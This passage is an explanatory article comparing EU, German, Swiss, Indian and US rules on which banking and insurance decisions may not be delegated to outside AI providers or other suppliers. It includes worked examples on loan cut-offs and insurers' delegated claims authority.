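# Which decisions banks, insurers and public bodies may not delegate to an external AI provider

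## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an outside AI provider?

Banks, insurers and public bodies buy many services from other companies, including payroll, call centres, computing power and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Lawyers call this outsourcing when the outside party performs a function that the institution would otherwise perform itself. Delegation means letting another party perform a task or make a decision that the law assigns to the institution. A city council that hires a firm to clean its offices has outsourced the cleaning, which raises no legal objection. If it lets a contractor decide which residents receive housing support, it has delegated a public power, which it may not have had the right to do.

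Limits on delegation long predate today's AI products. Financial supervisors published joint guidance on outsourcing in 2005. In December 2025 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree standards for large international banks, replaced that guidance for the banking sector with its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk*. The principles apply to nearly any service that an outside company supplies to a bank, whether or not it counts as outsourcing. The Committee lists specialist skill, lower costs and the freedom to concentrate on the core business among the reasons for buying such services.

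Institutions are now turning to AI for the same reasons. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest was testing AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to investigate and analyse customers' complaints, while JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work. Investigating a complaint is close to deciding it, so the old limits begin to matter there.

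### Why supervisors mind who does the work

A company needs a licence to take deposits or sell insurance. A supervisor grants the licence to one particular company after examining its capital, business plan and controls, and the people who will run it. Those people, the board and top executives, are called the management body and answer to the supervisor. If they run the firm badly, the supervisor can fine the firm, press for their removal or take the licence away.

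The supervisor has no such power over a software company that merely has a contract with the bank. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the major economies, reported that its members had difficulty monitoring AI suppliers outside the reach of financial regulation. Authorities can designate a few suppliers as critical third parties and oversee them directly. If suppliers made all of a bank's decisions, the supervisor would know very little about the people making them, despite knowing a great deal about the bank's managers.

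A supplier can also take over so much of the work that it needs a licence of its own. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for technology providers and social media platforms as well as licensed firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's warning that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a business from authorisation. Credit broking, payment services and financial advice are among the activities that may require it.

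A city office gets its powers from a statute rather than a licence. The statute gives a particular authority, sometimes a particular official, the power to grant or refuse a benefit. People who are refused then know whom to complain to, whose decision to appeal against and which politicians to vote out.

### A task, a decision and the responsibility for it

When someone applies for a loan, the bank can hand a supplier a task, such as reading the payslips or writing the reply. It can also hand over the decision to approve or refuse the loan. It can try to hand over responsibility too, meaning the duty to answer to the applicant, the supervisor and the courts if the decision turns out to be careless or unlawful.

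Institutions hand over tasks every day, usually without legal difficulty, but they hand over hardly any of the responsibility. A contract can shift some of the financial loss. The Basel Committee wants banks to consider, when they negotiate, their right to compensation from the supplier and any cap on the supplier's liability. A bank that has to compensate wrongly refused applicants may therefore recover part of the cost from its supplier, but the supervisor will still open its investigation at the bank.

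Delegating decisions causes most of the problems, partly because decisions are hard to distinguish from tasks. Suppose a supplier's software reads a payslip and records monthly pay of 2,100 euros instead of 2,700, and the bank's own formula then refuses the loan. Formally, the supplier did clerical work and the bank decided, but in practice the misreading determined the outcome. Whether an institution has delegated a decision depends a good deal on what its staff do with the supplier's output, and courts have already ruled on this question.

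### Three meanings of "may not delegate"

When a lawyer or supervisor tells an institution that it "may not delegate" something, the phrase can mean three things, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing.

In the strict sense, a non-delegable function is one that the institution must perform itself, with its own people, however careful its contract with a supplier. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for banks and their supervisors across the EU, set an outer limit of this sort in its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, under which a bank must not outsource so much that it becomes an "empty shell". The EBA's *Draft consultation paper on the guidelines on sound management of third-party risk* (2025) applies the limit to every use of outside providers and describes an empty shell as a firm that lacks the substance to remain authorised. The EBA published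 the final guidelines on 18 September 2026. *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that they will replace the 2019 text once they take effect, on a date the EBA had not yet specified, and that they leave computing services to a separate EU regulation.

The empty-shell limit applies to the firm as a whole, so it gives little help in judging whether a single loan decision may be delegated. A more specific example is the choice of which services an outside provider should or should not perform, which the Basel Committee expects to be part of a strategy approved by the board of directors. The board can take advice on that choice, but it could hardly let a supplier make it.

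Far more often, "may not delegate" means that an outside party may do the work, but the institution is as responsible for it as if it had done the work itself. This principle, called retained responsibility, prohibits very little on its own. The Basel Committee says that using outside providers should not diminish a bank's responsibility to meet its obligations to customers and supervisors. Some suppliers, especially cloud companies, offer "shared responsibility" terms, under which the supplier typically secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. The Committee accepts such terms but holds that the board keeps ultimate responsibility for overseeing the risk. The FCA took the same position on AI agents in November 2026. Albu reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it.

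A firm that delegates a decision is still responsible for it, and cannot meet that responsibility by signing a form. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls those risks require. The Basel Committee wants a bank's own staff to know enough to judge the supplier, though outside experts may supplement their knowledge. A bank where nobody can evaluate the model behind its loan software would fall short of both expectations, even if every loan decision so far had been sound.

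In other cases the phrase means that a human, or the holder of a particular office, must decide. This restricts who or what makes the choice, whether or not the software comes from an outside provider. *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, by Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes a proposal for the FCA's own use of AI in authorising, supervising and disciplining firms. The FCA would develop AI up to the levels at which a person gives advice or approval, but not to the level at which a person only observes. Human supervisors would remain responsible for the key decisions. This is a recommendation about future practice, and is much weaker than a statute naming the official who must sign.

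A rule that a person must make a decision is stricter than an expectation that people oversee it. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* summarises the FSB's draft practices, under which financial institutions would fit human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. A firm could then let software settle small, routine cases while people checked samples and error rates. A rule that a person must decide would forbid this. Institutions usually offer human review to satisfy such a rule, meaning that a person with the authority, time and information to reject a model's output examines it, so approving files faster than anyone could read them does not count.

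A single case can involve delegation in one of these three senses but not another. A bank that lets software it wrote itself refuse loans without human review has kept the function inside, but it would break a rule that a person must decide. If it instead pays an agency whose staff make each decision by hand, people are deciding, but they are outside the bank. A rule naming a particular official is stricter still, since it can exclude the official's own colleagues as well as contractors and software. The institution remains responsible in all these cases. When someone says a decision "cannot be delegated to AI", it helps to ask which of the three rules they mean because, depending on the rule, the remedy is to bring the work back in, supervise the supplier better, or put a person with real authority in charge of the case.

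### How a foundation model reaches an institution

Software has helped make credit decisions for decades. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 92% of a sample of 85 EU banks were using AI in September 2025, mostly of older kinds. A traditional credit-scoring model learns from structured records, generally the bank's own, so the bank can usually find out what data it learned from.

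A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which many firms build products. The AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, is the company that develops the model and sells access to it, directly or through other vendors. In training, the provider adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model predicts its training text well. Further training on narrower material, called fine-tuning, then fits the model to particular work. The finished model can summarise a file, draft a letter or apply written criteria to a case without anyone programming each task separately.

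Several companies usually stand between that model and a loan officer. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. An institution often has a contract only for the application. The Basel Committee calls each company behind it in the subcontracting chain an "nth party", a supplier of the bank's supplier. Control typically divides roughly as follows.

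- **Training.** The AI provider chooses the data and decides what behaviour to reward. Crisanto and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot see the training data of such models, and that bias often enters at this stage, where the institution has little power to correct it.
- **Hosting.** A cloud company runs the model on its machines and controls their location, capacity and reliability. Some AI providers do this themselves.
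- **Instructions.** The software vendor writes the standing text that goes to the model with every case, such as an order to list any debts the applicant left out. The vendor also chooses which documents the model receives and what the program does with the answer. The institution may be able to change some of this.
- **Use.** The institution chooses which cases to put through the product, who sees the output and whether that person may depart from it.
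- **Updates.** The AI provider releases new versions and retires old ones. A vendor can often stay on a fixed version for a time, and the institution may learn of a change only when the vendor mentions it or when refusals begin to look different.
- **Withdrawal.** The provider can retire the model, the cloud company can drop it and the vendor can switch to a competitor. The institution can stop using the product, but to do so safely it needs an exit plan, a documented and tested way to move the function to another supplier or back in-house.

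This division changes if the institution downloads a model that its developer has released for anyone to run. The institution can then keep one version as long as it likes, although the developer still did the training. The FSB found that some firms classify a bought model that they have modified in-house as "third-party", while others classify it as "internally developed".

Crisanto and colleagues describe model developers as typically accountable for how their choice of data affects a model's behaviour and bias, and financial institutions as responsible for how the model uses data in practice. This division fairly reflects who can fix which problems, but the institution remains responsible for its decisions. A supervisor who finds that a bank has refused loans unfairly will pursue the bank, even if the cause lies in training that the bank never saw.

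### One model, three institutions

In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized bank decides on loans, a health insurer on claims and a city office on benefits. The bank licenses loan-processing software from a vendor that accesses a foundation model through a cloud company. The insurer hires a claims administrator whose software connects directly to the AI provider. The city buys a case-management system from a public-sector IT contractor that uses a different cloud company. All three institutions use the same model. Each might hand over five choices, from the wording of a letter to the policy behind every case.

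| | Bank (loans) | Health insurer (claims) | City office (benefits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the letter | Tell the applicant the outcome and the reasons | Tell the patient what the policy covers and why | Ask the resident for missing documents |
| Establishing the facts | Record income and debts from payslips and bank statements | Match the medical records to the treatment billed | Compare declared income with official records |
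| Recommending an outcome | Estimate the risk of default and suggest approval or refusal | Suggest whether the treatment was medically necessary | Flag a claim as suspicious or suggest an award |
| Deciding the case | Approve or refuse the loan | Pay or deny the claim | Grant, refuse or stop the benefit |
| Setting the policy | Fix the level of risk above which the bank refuses | Write the criteria for medical necessity | Write the guidance on hardship cases |

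Even drafting the letter involves a choice, because the drafter picks the reasons that the applicant will read and may later dispute. A mistake in the letter usually harms one person, while a mistake in the policy affects everyone who applies. The top and bottom rows can also overlap. If the bank's vendor instructs the model to treat a gap in employment as a warning sign, it has written a small part of the bank's lending policy, which the board may never have seen.

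Because the three institutions use the same AI provider, they also share what supervisors call concentration risk, the danger that arises when one or more institutions depend on the same few suppliers. If the provider released a new version that read scanned documents less accurately, the bank could misjudge incomes, the insurer could misread medical records and the city could wrongly stop benefits in the same week, and each could believe the fault was its own.

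## Which decisions may a bank not delegate?

Whether the bank in that example may let the vendor's software approve loans on its own depends on the country. EU and German rules bar the bank from outsourcing the management body's responsibilities but do not settle whether it may delegate most individual decisions. Swiss and Indian supervisors name particular decisions that a supplier may not make. US supervisors have no such list and hold the bank responsible for whatever its suppliers do. In none of these countries, though, may the vendor run the lending business while the board only watches, for reasons that go back to a 2005 paper.

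### Why supervisors drew a line

In February 2005 the Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, published *Outsourcing in Financial Services*. Firms were moving work to companies that no financial supervisor regulated, some of them on other continents. The Joint Forum asked how these firms could stay in charge of their own business and prove it to a supervisor. One of its case studies covered German "loan factories", companies that processed loans for several banks.

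Of the nine principles in the Joint Forum's paper, seven are for firms and two are for supervisors. A firm's outsourcing must not reduce its ability to meet its obligations to customers and regulators, or get in the way of supervision. The board remains responsible for the policy on which activities the firm may outsource. The Joint Forum did not reserve any particular decision for the firm, because it was concerned with whether the firm kept control. For example, if a supervisor orders a bank to stop a type of lending, someone at the bank must be able to carry out the order without first asking a contractor whether that is possible.

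The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the EBA, took a firmer position in its *Guidelines on Outsourcing* (December 2006). It considered the outsourcing of "core management functions" generally incompatible with senior managers' duty to run the bank on their own responsibility. Its examples were setting the risk strategy and risk policy (and with them the amount of risk the bank could bear), overseeing operations, and final responsibility towards customers and supervisors. The same passage appears in the Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Outsourcing Risk Guidance Note for Banks*.

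The Basel Committee's principles of December 2025 reflect the same concern. Nine of the twelve are for banks and three are for supervisors, and like the Joint Forum's 2005 paper, they do not list forbidden decisions. The 2005 paper covered activities that a firm would normally undertake itself. Hardly any bank would train its own foundation model, so a bank could have argued that buying access to one was an ordinary purchase outside that guidance. The 2025 principles have wider coverage, which makes that argument much harder to make.

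### What the management body keeps under the EU guidelines

The EBA's 2019 outsourcing guidelines replaced the CEBS text. In place of "core management functions" they have a list of matters for which the management body always remains responsible and accountable:

- meeting the conditions of the bank's licence, including any that the supervisor has added
- the bank's internal organisation
- finding, assessing and managing conflicts of interest
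- setting strategies and policies, such as the business model, the framework for managing risk and the risk appetite, meaning how much risk the bank is willing to take
- overseeing day-to-day management, including all the risks that come with suppliers
- the board's own supervisory role, which includes monitoring the executives' decisions

The EBA's *Draft Guidelines on the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), the consultation version of what became EBA/GL/2026/09 in September 2026, kept these six and added two. The management body would also approve and review the policy for keeping services running when suppliers are involved, and the internal audit plans that cover suppliers. Both closely follow duties that boards already had under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU regulation on financial firms' computing risks. They specify more exactly which documents a board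 must approve, but neither concerns a decision about a customer.

The bigger change is that the new guidelines reach beyond outsourcing. A bank that buys property valuations and has never employed a valuer would have to ask whether they apply, even though it has outsourced nothing. Morrison Foerster notes that the exclusions include market information services and services of little importance, that the structure otherwise resembles the 2019 text, and that banks will have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line. (Access to a foundation model will often count as a computing service and so fall under DORA instead.)

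A consultant may draft the risk appetite statement, and a supplier may calculate what a looser policy would cost. But the board must adopt the policy as its own, and the EBA expects it to know what it is adopting. Using suppliers must not lower the suitability standards for directors and senior managers, and a bank must be able to challenge the quality of a supplier's work. According to the EBA's draft, a purely formal check that the supplier meets the rules is not enough.

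The ban on becoming an "empty shell" reinforces the list. It is partly aimed at foreign groups that set up an EU subsidiary to gain market access and then leave the real work with the parent abroad. Under the draft, a bank avoids becoming a shell if its management body carries out its responsibilities, its structure is clear enough for auditors and supervisors to examine, it oversees any supplier that performs operational work for its control functions, and it has the knowledge and staff to do all this. It must also be able to make and carry out decisions about its business, including the parts that a supplier performs. For the bank with the loan software, that could mean being able to tighten its lending criteria next week without waiting for the vendor's next release.

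These are guidelines, so their legal force is limited. The EBA (2025) bases them mainly on its mandate under the EU's banking directive to harmonise how banks govern themselves. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must tell the EBA why. In practice, a bank's own supervisor can enforce the substance, because most of the list restates conditions of the bank's licence.

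### Investment services and the German rules

Lending is not an investment service, but many banks also manage portfolios or trade for clients. That work falls under MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, and under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which applies to firms directly. Article 31 of the regulation allows a firm to outsource critical or important functions on four conditions:

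1. Senior management does not delegate its responsibility.
2. The firm's relationship with its clients, and its obligations to them, stay the same.
3. The firm continues to meet the conditions for its authorisation.
4. No other condition on which it received that authorisation falls away or changes.

The firm must also keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier. The overlap with the banking guidelines is deliberate. CEBS's *Mapping of outsourcing requirements* compares the 2006 guidelines with the investment rules of the time, and CEBS had already aligned its treatment of senior managers' responsibilities with those rules. The EBA's 2025 draft repeats all four conditions.

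Article 31 does not stop a firm from outsourcing the investment decisions themselves. Article 32 even sets the terms on which a firm may outsource the management of clients' portfolios to a company outside the EU. The company must be authorised and effectively supervised for that service in its home country, and its supervisor must have a cooperation agreement with the firm's supervisor. The EU thus relies on the supplier's licence, whereas another country might forbid the arrangement.

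Germany's banking supervisor, BaFin, is more explicit about management. Under section AT 9 of the 2024 version of its minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk), a bank may in principle outsource any activity except the management tasks of its executives, as long as its business organisation remains sound. BaFin's explanatory notes identify these tasks as planning, coordinating and controlling the enterprise and appointing its senior staff. The notes also list tasks that a law or other rule expressly assigns to the executives, such as setting strategy and deciding on large exposures.

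The German Banking Act generally requires a unanimous decision by all of a bank's executives before the bank grants a large exposure, which is lending to one client, or a group of connected clients, that reaches 10% of the bank's core capital. For example, a German bank with core capital of 500 million euros would have to put a loan of 50 million to its full executive board, while the rules on outsourcing would let it outsource much of the work on a loan of 20,000 euros, potentially including the decision.

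BaFin separates management tasks from the departments that help managers perform them, such as risk control, compliance and internal audit. A bank may outsource parts of these departments, but it may outsource a whole department only in limited cases, for example to its parent bank. A small bank may also outsource its whole compliance or internal audit department. A bank that outsources a whole department must still keep enough knowledge and experience to monitor the supplier.

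### Countries that name the decisions

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, in principle allows banks to outsource any significant function, with a few exceptions set out in its Circular 2018/3 on outsourcing. Three of these are similar to the exceptions for German banks: the board's direction, supervision and control of the company; the central tasks of the executive board; and functions that involve strategic decisions. FINMA also bars banks from outsourcing decisions to start or end a business relationship with a customer.

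This last exception applies even to individual cases. A supplier may collect a new customer's documents, check the passport and compare the name with sanctions lists, but the bank must decide whether to accept the customer. Refusing an account can shut someone out of ordinary economic life, and accepting the wrong customer can expose the bank to money laundering, so it is understandable that FINMA singled out this decision rather than, for example, the interest rate on a mortgage.

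The Reserve Bank of India goes furthest. In November 2006, a few weeks before CEBS used the same phrase, it told banks not to outsource "core management functions", and it went on to say which functions it had in mind. They include internal audit and compliance, along with three kinds of decision:

- whether a customer meets the know-your-customer rules for opening a deposit account
- whether to sanction, that is approve, a loan, retail loans included
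- how to manage the bank's investment portfolio

In November 2025 the Reserve Bank consolidated its existing instructions and moved its outsourcing rules into new directions for each type of lender. The list of decisions a bank may not outsource includes approving retail loans. This matters most for automation, because a bank cannot argue that small loans are routine and therefore clerical. The list does not require a person to approve each loan, so a bank could comply by using its own scoring system.

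The EU will soon have a list of this kind for money laundering. The EBA left that area out of its new guidelines because Article 18 of a 2024 regulation already covers outsourcing there. Under that article, from July 2027, a bank may not outsource the approval of its internal policies against money laundering, the approval of its criteria for detecting suspicious transactions, the decision on a customer's risk profile, or the decision to enter into a business relationship. An EU bank will then be in much the same position as a Swiss one when it takes on a customer, although the rule does not directly address whether the customer is a good credit risk.

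### Why the United States has no list

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued joint guidance on third-party relationships to replace their separate guidance. Under the joint guidance, a bank that uses a third party remains responsible for operating safely and soundly and for complying with the law, but the guidance does not list decisions that the bank must make itself.

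US banking agencies probably have two reasons for not listing decisions that a bank may not delegate. First, their guidance does not have the force of law, and they confirmed in 2021 rules that they will not take enforcement action for a breach of guidance alone. A prohibition would need a statute or regulation. Second, they supervise thousands of banks, many of them small and heavily dependent on suppliers, and expect each bank to match its oversight to the risk of each supplier relationship. A list that suited the largest banks could leave a small rural bank unable to function.

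Retained responsibility must then serve the purpose that a prohibition serves in India. The agencies describe a cycle of planning, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring and ending the relationship, with the closest attention to critical activities. A bank that lets a technology company approve loans in its name would need to know the criteria, obtain the data and test whether the results follow them, and be able to stop the arrangement. The board oversees this process and holds management to account.

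US federal regulations require a bank's board to approve its real estate lending policies at least once a year. US consumer credit rules require a lender to give refused applicants the specific main reasons on request, which it can hardly do if none of its staff know how the supplier's software reached the result. An American bank may use an agent to identify new customers, but the bank is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The Reserve Bank of India would limit such an agent to collecting and checking documents.

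The American approach can take longer to establish a breach. If a supervisor in India finds a supplier approving loans, that alone is a breach. A supervisor in the United States has to show that the bank managed the supplier badly or broke some other rule, and by then the loans may already have gone bad. But the American approach can also cover a bank that approves every loan itself without knowing how its supplier calculates the scores.

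### Policy, cut-off and approval in the running example

The bank with the loan software makes three decisions that a supplier could take over. It sets a credit policy, including which customers to lend to and how much it can afford to lose. It sets the cut-off score for refusing a loan. It then approves or refuses each application.

| | Credit policy | Cut-off score | Single approval |
|---|---|---|---|
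| **EU (EBA guidelines)** | Management body must set it; a supplier may advise | Belongs with the policy if it determines how much risk the bank takes | May go to a supplier, under strict conditions |
| **Germany** | Executives must set it | As in the EU | May go to a supplier, except for large exposures |
| **Switzerland** | Bank must set it, as a strategic decision | Probably the bank, at least for the main loan products | Bank must decide if the loan starts a customer relationship |
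| **India** | Bank must set it | Bank, since the score largely determines the approval | Bank must decide, however small the loan |
| **United States** | Board must oversee it, and approve it for real estate loans | No express rule; bank answers for the result | May go to a supplier; bank answers for the result |

The countries nearly agree on how far a bank may delegate its credit policy. In all of them, a bank can buy a draft from a consultant, but its board would be in trouble if it signed the draft without reading it.

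The jurisdictions differ most on whether a bank may outsource the approval of individual loans. Under the EU guidelines, a bank would have to treat loan approval as a critical or important function if that activity needs a licence, and CEBS had already restricted the outsourcing of such lending in 2006. A contract under which a loan-processing company approves loans using the bank's criteria could therefore be lawful in Germany, but it would breach the rules in India. A Swiss bank would have to distinguish new customers from existing ones, because FINMA's exception for new relationships does not clearly cover an existing customer who asks for a second loan.

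The cut-off is the hardest of the three to classify, because it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the bank earns 600 euros on a loan that the customer repays and loses 5,000 on one that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank breaks even when 600 × (1 − *p*) = 5,000 × *p*, or when *p* is about 10.7%. A cautious board might refuse anyone above 8%, and a board seeking growth might go up to 10%. That choice reflects the bank's risk appetite, and under the EBA list it belongs to the management body or to people acting within limits it has set.

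A bank that sets its own cut-off can still lose control of its lending policy when the vendor updates the model. Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose estimated default risk is above 8%, and a new version of the foundation model lowers some estimates from 9% to 7%. The bank now lends to people it refused last month, although the board has not changed the cut-off. This is what the board intended if the new estimates are more accurate, but if they are wrong, the vendor has loosened the policy without anyone deciding to. Unless the bank compares scores before and after the update, it may not notice the change. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, a bank that uses automated models for credit decisions should understand their methods, input data, assumptions and limitations.

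### Is "management" too vague to bind anyone?

Banks have complained from the start that these rules are vague. CEBS's summary of the responses to its first consultation, in the EBA's archive, records that some commentators could see no difference between "core management functions" and "material activities". Many also objected to risk management as an example of a core management function, because it happens at several levels of a bank. This objection was reasonable, since a branch manager who declines an overdraft is managing risk, and so is the board when it withdraws from commercial property.

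The objection is also that the category of management would do little to guide a bank that is deciding whether to buy loan software. If almost any activity can count as management, a supervisor can condemn an arrangement after it fails, and the bank cannot know beforehand what is safe. If only the board's formal resolutions count, the bank can outsource everything else.

Supervisors have answered partly by narrowing the category of decisions that a bank may not delegate. The final CEBS text referred to setting the risk strategy and risk policy, which is not a branch manager's job. BaFin's notes narrow the category further by separating executives' own tasks from the work of the departments that assist them. The Reserve Bank of India similarly treats internal audit at finance companies as a management process but allows the auditors to be on contract.

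Regulators have also explained why a bank must retain knowledge of the work it outsources. In a later summary in the EBA archive, respondents asked why senior managers had to keep core competence, and whether the purpose was to let the bank take the activity back or hire another supplier. Under the EBA's 2025 draft, a bank must be able to do at least one of three things with a critical or important function within a suitable time: transfer it to another supplier, take it back, or stop the business that depends on it. A bank therefore needs people who know enough to choose between those options and carry one out, but it doesn't need the staff to do everything itself.

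Supervisors can also defend some of the remaining vagueness. A savings bank with forty employees and an international group cannot sensibly keep the same tasks in-house, and the EBA expects banks and supervisors to apply its guidelines in proportion to size and complexity. Precise lists also have gaps. India's list covers loan approval but not the estimate of default risk that almost entirely determines it, so a supervisor there would still have to rely on the general wording about core management functions.

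The reply is convincing for credit policy and large exposures, where a supervisor can ask who took the decision and what they knew. It is less convincing for cut-offs, the weight a model gives to a gap in employment, and the vendor's standing instructions. These settings affect thousands of loans, but the board may never see them, and a bank gets very little guidance on them from the word "management". The EBA's requirement that a bank be able to take and implement its own decisions about functions a supplier performs is more practical, because a supervisor can test it by asking the bank to change one of these settings and checking whether anyone there knows where to find it.

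## Which decisions may an insurer not delegate?

Insurers have long let outsiders make binding decisions in their name, so insurance law is more specific than banking law about how much authority an outsider may hold. An agent who "binds cover" commits the insurer to a policy before anyone at the insurer has seen the application. A claims administrator may pay or refuse a claim without asking the insurer. This makes commercial sense because, for example, an agent in a fishing port probably knows the local boats better than head office does.

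Delegation has also gone badly wrong. *Failed Promises*, a 1990 US congressional report, examined a series of insurer failures, including that of Transit Casualty, which had let agents write policies in its name with very little control. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators write model laws for states to adopt, produced texts on two kinds of outsider. Managing general agents run part of an insurer's business, usually including the decision on whom to insure. Third-party administrators collect premiums and handle claims, often for health cover.

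### What an EU insurer must keep

The EBA's counterpart for insurance is the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, or EIOPA. EIOPA's *Outsourcing*, an entry in its online rulebook, gives the text of Article 49 of the Solvency II directive. An insurer that outsources any function or insurance activity remains fully responsible for its obligations under the directive. If the function is critical or important, the arrangement must not:

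- materially impair the quality of the insurer's governance
- unduly increase operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems
- impair the supervisor's ability to check that the insurer meets its obligations
- undermine continuous and satisfactory service to policyholders

All four conditions concern the effects of an arrangement, so an insurer cannot tell from them in advance that a particular decision must stay in-house. According to EIOPA's explanatory notes, an insurer can in principle outsource any function, while its management body keeps the ultimate responsibility. EIOPA classes underwriting (deciding whether to accept a risk and on what terms), claims handling, and the design and pricing of products as critical or important, but an insurer may outsource all of them.

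In exchange for this freedom, the insurer must have a demanding contract with its supplier. Article 274 of a 2015 regulation, included in EIOPA's rulebook, lists the terms. The insurer must be able to give the supplier both general guidelines and individual instructions. The insurer, its auditor and its supervisor must have access to information about the work and to the supplier's premises, and the supplier must answer questions the supervisor puts to it directly. A supplier that wants to leave must give enough notice for the insurer to find an alternative. The right to give individual instructions matters most for automated claims. A supplier that can change its software only for all its customers at once would struggle to honour that right, unless the insurer's staff can override the result in a single case.

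Solvency II requires insurers to have four "key functions": risk management, compliance, internal audit and the actuarial function, which coordinates the estimate of how much money the insurer needs for future claims. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance*, in force since 2016, an insurer may outsource these functions, but it must designate someone inside the firm who has overall responsibility and knows enough to challenge the supplier's results, and give the supervisor that person's name. By comparison, BaFin lets banks outsource a whole control department only in limited cases.

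The same guidelines come closest to listing the decisions an insurer may not delegate. The management body sets the insurer's risk appetite and overall limits and approves its main risk policies. At least two of the people who effectively run the insurer must take part in any significant decision. The management body also approves each outsourcing of a critical function, and the insurer must notify its supervisor beforehand. EIOPA suggests at least six weeks' notice, which gives the supervisor time to object. An insurer that planned to hand its claims to an AI-based administrator would therefore notify its supervisor before the administrator handled any claims.

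Supervisors have had trouble deciding where an insurance agent's ordinary work stops and outsourcing begins. EIOPA treats an agent who introduces customers, prepares contracts or helps with a claim as a distributor, but applies the outsourcing rules to an agent with authority to underwrite or settle claims on the insurer's behalf. The Maltese financial supervisor's template for checking contracts applies Article 274 to delegated underwriting, claims and distribution (MFSA, 2024). In July 2025, EIOPA was still following up a recommendation to Denmark on this boundary (EIOPA, 2025). An AI agent that chats with a customer, quotes a price and issues the policy would be close to the boundary.

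EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation in April on shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including those on governance. The proposal would delete around 83 of 294 guidelines, and the revised set would take effect on 30 January 2027, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe's summary, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026). Insurance Europe, the industry federation, pointed out in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that removing a guideline does not lighten an insurer's duties if the underlying law stays in force. It also called EIOPA's computing examples of critical functions outdated, because DORA now covers that area.

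### Authority with a ceiling

American states use numerical thresholds to regulate delegated authority. Most have adopted some version of the NAIC's model act on managing general agents, or a similar law, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What insurance pros should know about MGA regulation* (2020). Washington State's *Managing General Agents Act*, for example, covers an outsider who manages part of an insurer's business and underwrites premiums worth at least 5% of the insurer's policyholder surplus (roughly its assets minus its liabilities) in a quarter or a year. The law applies only if the outsider also negotiates reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or handles claims above a certain size, which is $10,000 in the NAIC text.

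Such an agent may accept or reject customers, but only within written guidelines. These must cover the maximum premium volume per year, the basis of the rates, the types of risk, the limits of liability, the exclusions, the territory, the rules on cancellation and the longest policy period. An agent authorized to settle claims needs the insurer's approval before paying any claim above a specified amount, which may not exceed 1% of the insurer's surplus.

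For an insurer with a surplus of $200 million, the ceiling could be at most $2 million. The insurer would usually see a large claim well before it reached that amount. Wisconsin's rule, published by the state legislature, requires the agent to send the insurer the file once a claim may reach 0.5% of surplus ($1 million in this example), or the insurer's own limit if that is lower. Both states also require the file if the claim involves a coverage dispute or stays open for more than six months.

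In Washington, only an officer of the insurer who is not affiliated with the agent may have authority to bind reinsurance, although the agent may use automatic contracts that follow the insurer's guidelines. The agent may not appoint an agent of its own. The insurer may not put the agent's directors or employees on its board, and must inspect the agent's underwriting and claims work on site at least twice a year. The law treats the agent's acts as the insurer's acts, and the state may examine the agent as if it were the insurer.

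An agent who shares in the profits, and can influence them by controlling claim payments or the estimates of future claims, has a reason to make a bad year look good. Washington therefore makes such agents wait for their share, one year for property insurance and five for casualty insurance, which covers liability for injury and damage to others.

These limits were a response to insurer insolvencies, and they mostly stop an agent from committing too much of the insurer's money. An agent who refuses too many claims never reaches the ceiling. The Washington law requires the agent to report every claim, but the insurer would usually receive the file on a refused claim only if it asked or the customer disputed the refusal.

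In Delaware and Iowa, an insurer may let a third-party administrator judge claims but must itself set the rules for judging them. Under the Delaware Department of Insurance's *Third Party Administrators*, a regulation on health cover, the insurer determines the benefits, premium rates, underwriting criteria and claims payment procedures, and gives the administrator the rules in writing. The Iowa Legislature's *Responsibilities of the insurer* reserves the same four matters to the insurer. If an administrator serves more than 100 of an insurer's members, the insurer must review it at least twice a year in Delaware and at least once a year in Iowa.

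Delaware also forbids an administrator and an insurer to agree on fees that depend on savings in settling claims. The administrator may be paid per claim processed or as a share of premiums, so it gains nothing from refusing a claim. This rule probably helps claimants more than any other American rule on delegated authority.

Outside companies normally administer American health plans, and the outside company is often an insurer. Many employers pay their staff's medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer to run the plan. According to estimates cited by the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement (ACHI, 2025), such contracts covered 76% of Cigna's members in 2020, 59% of Aetna's and 42% of UnitedHealthcare's.

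### Refusals that need a doctor

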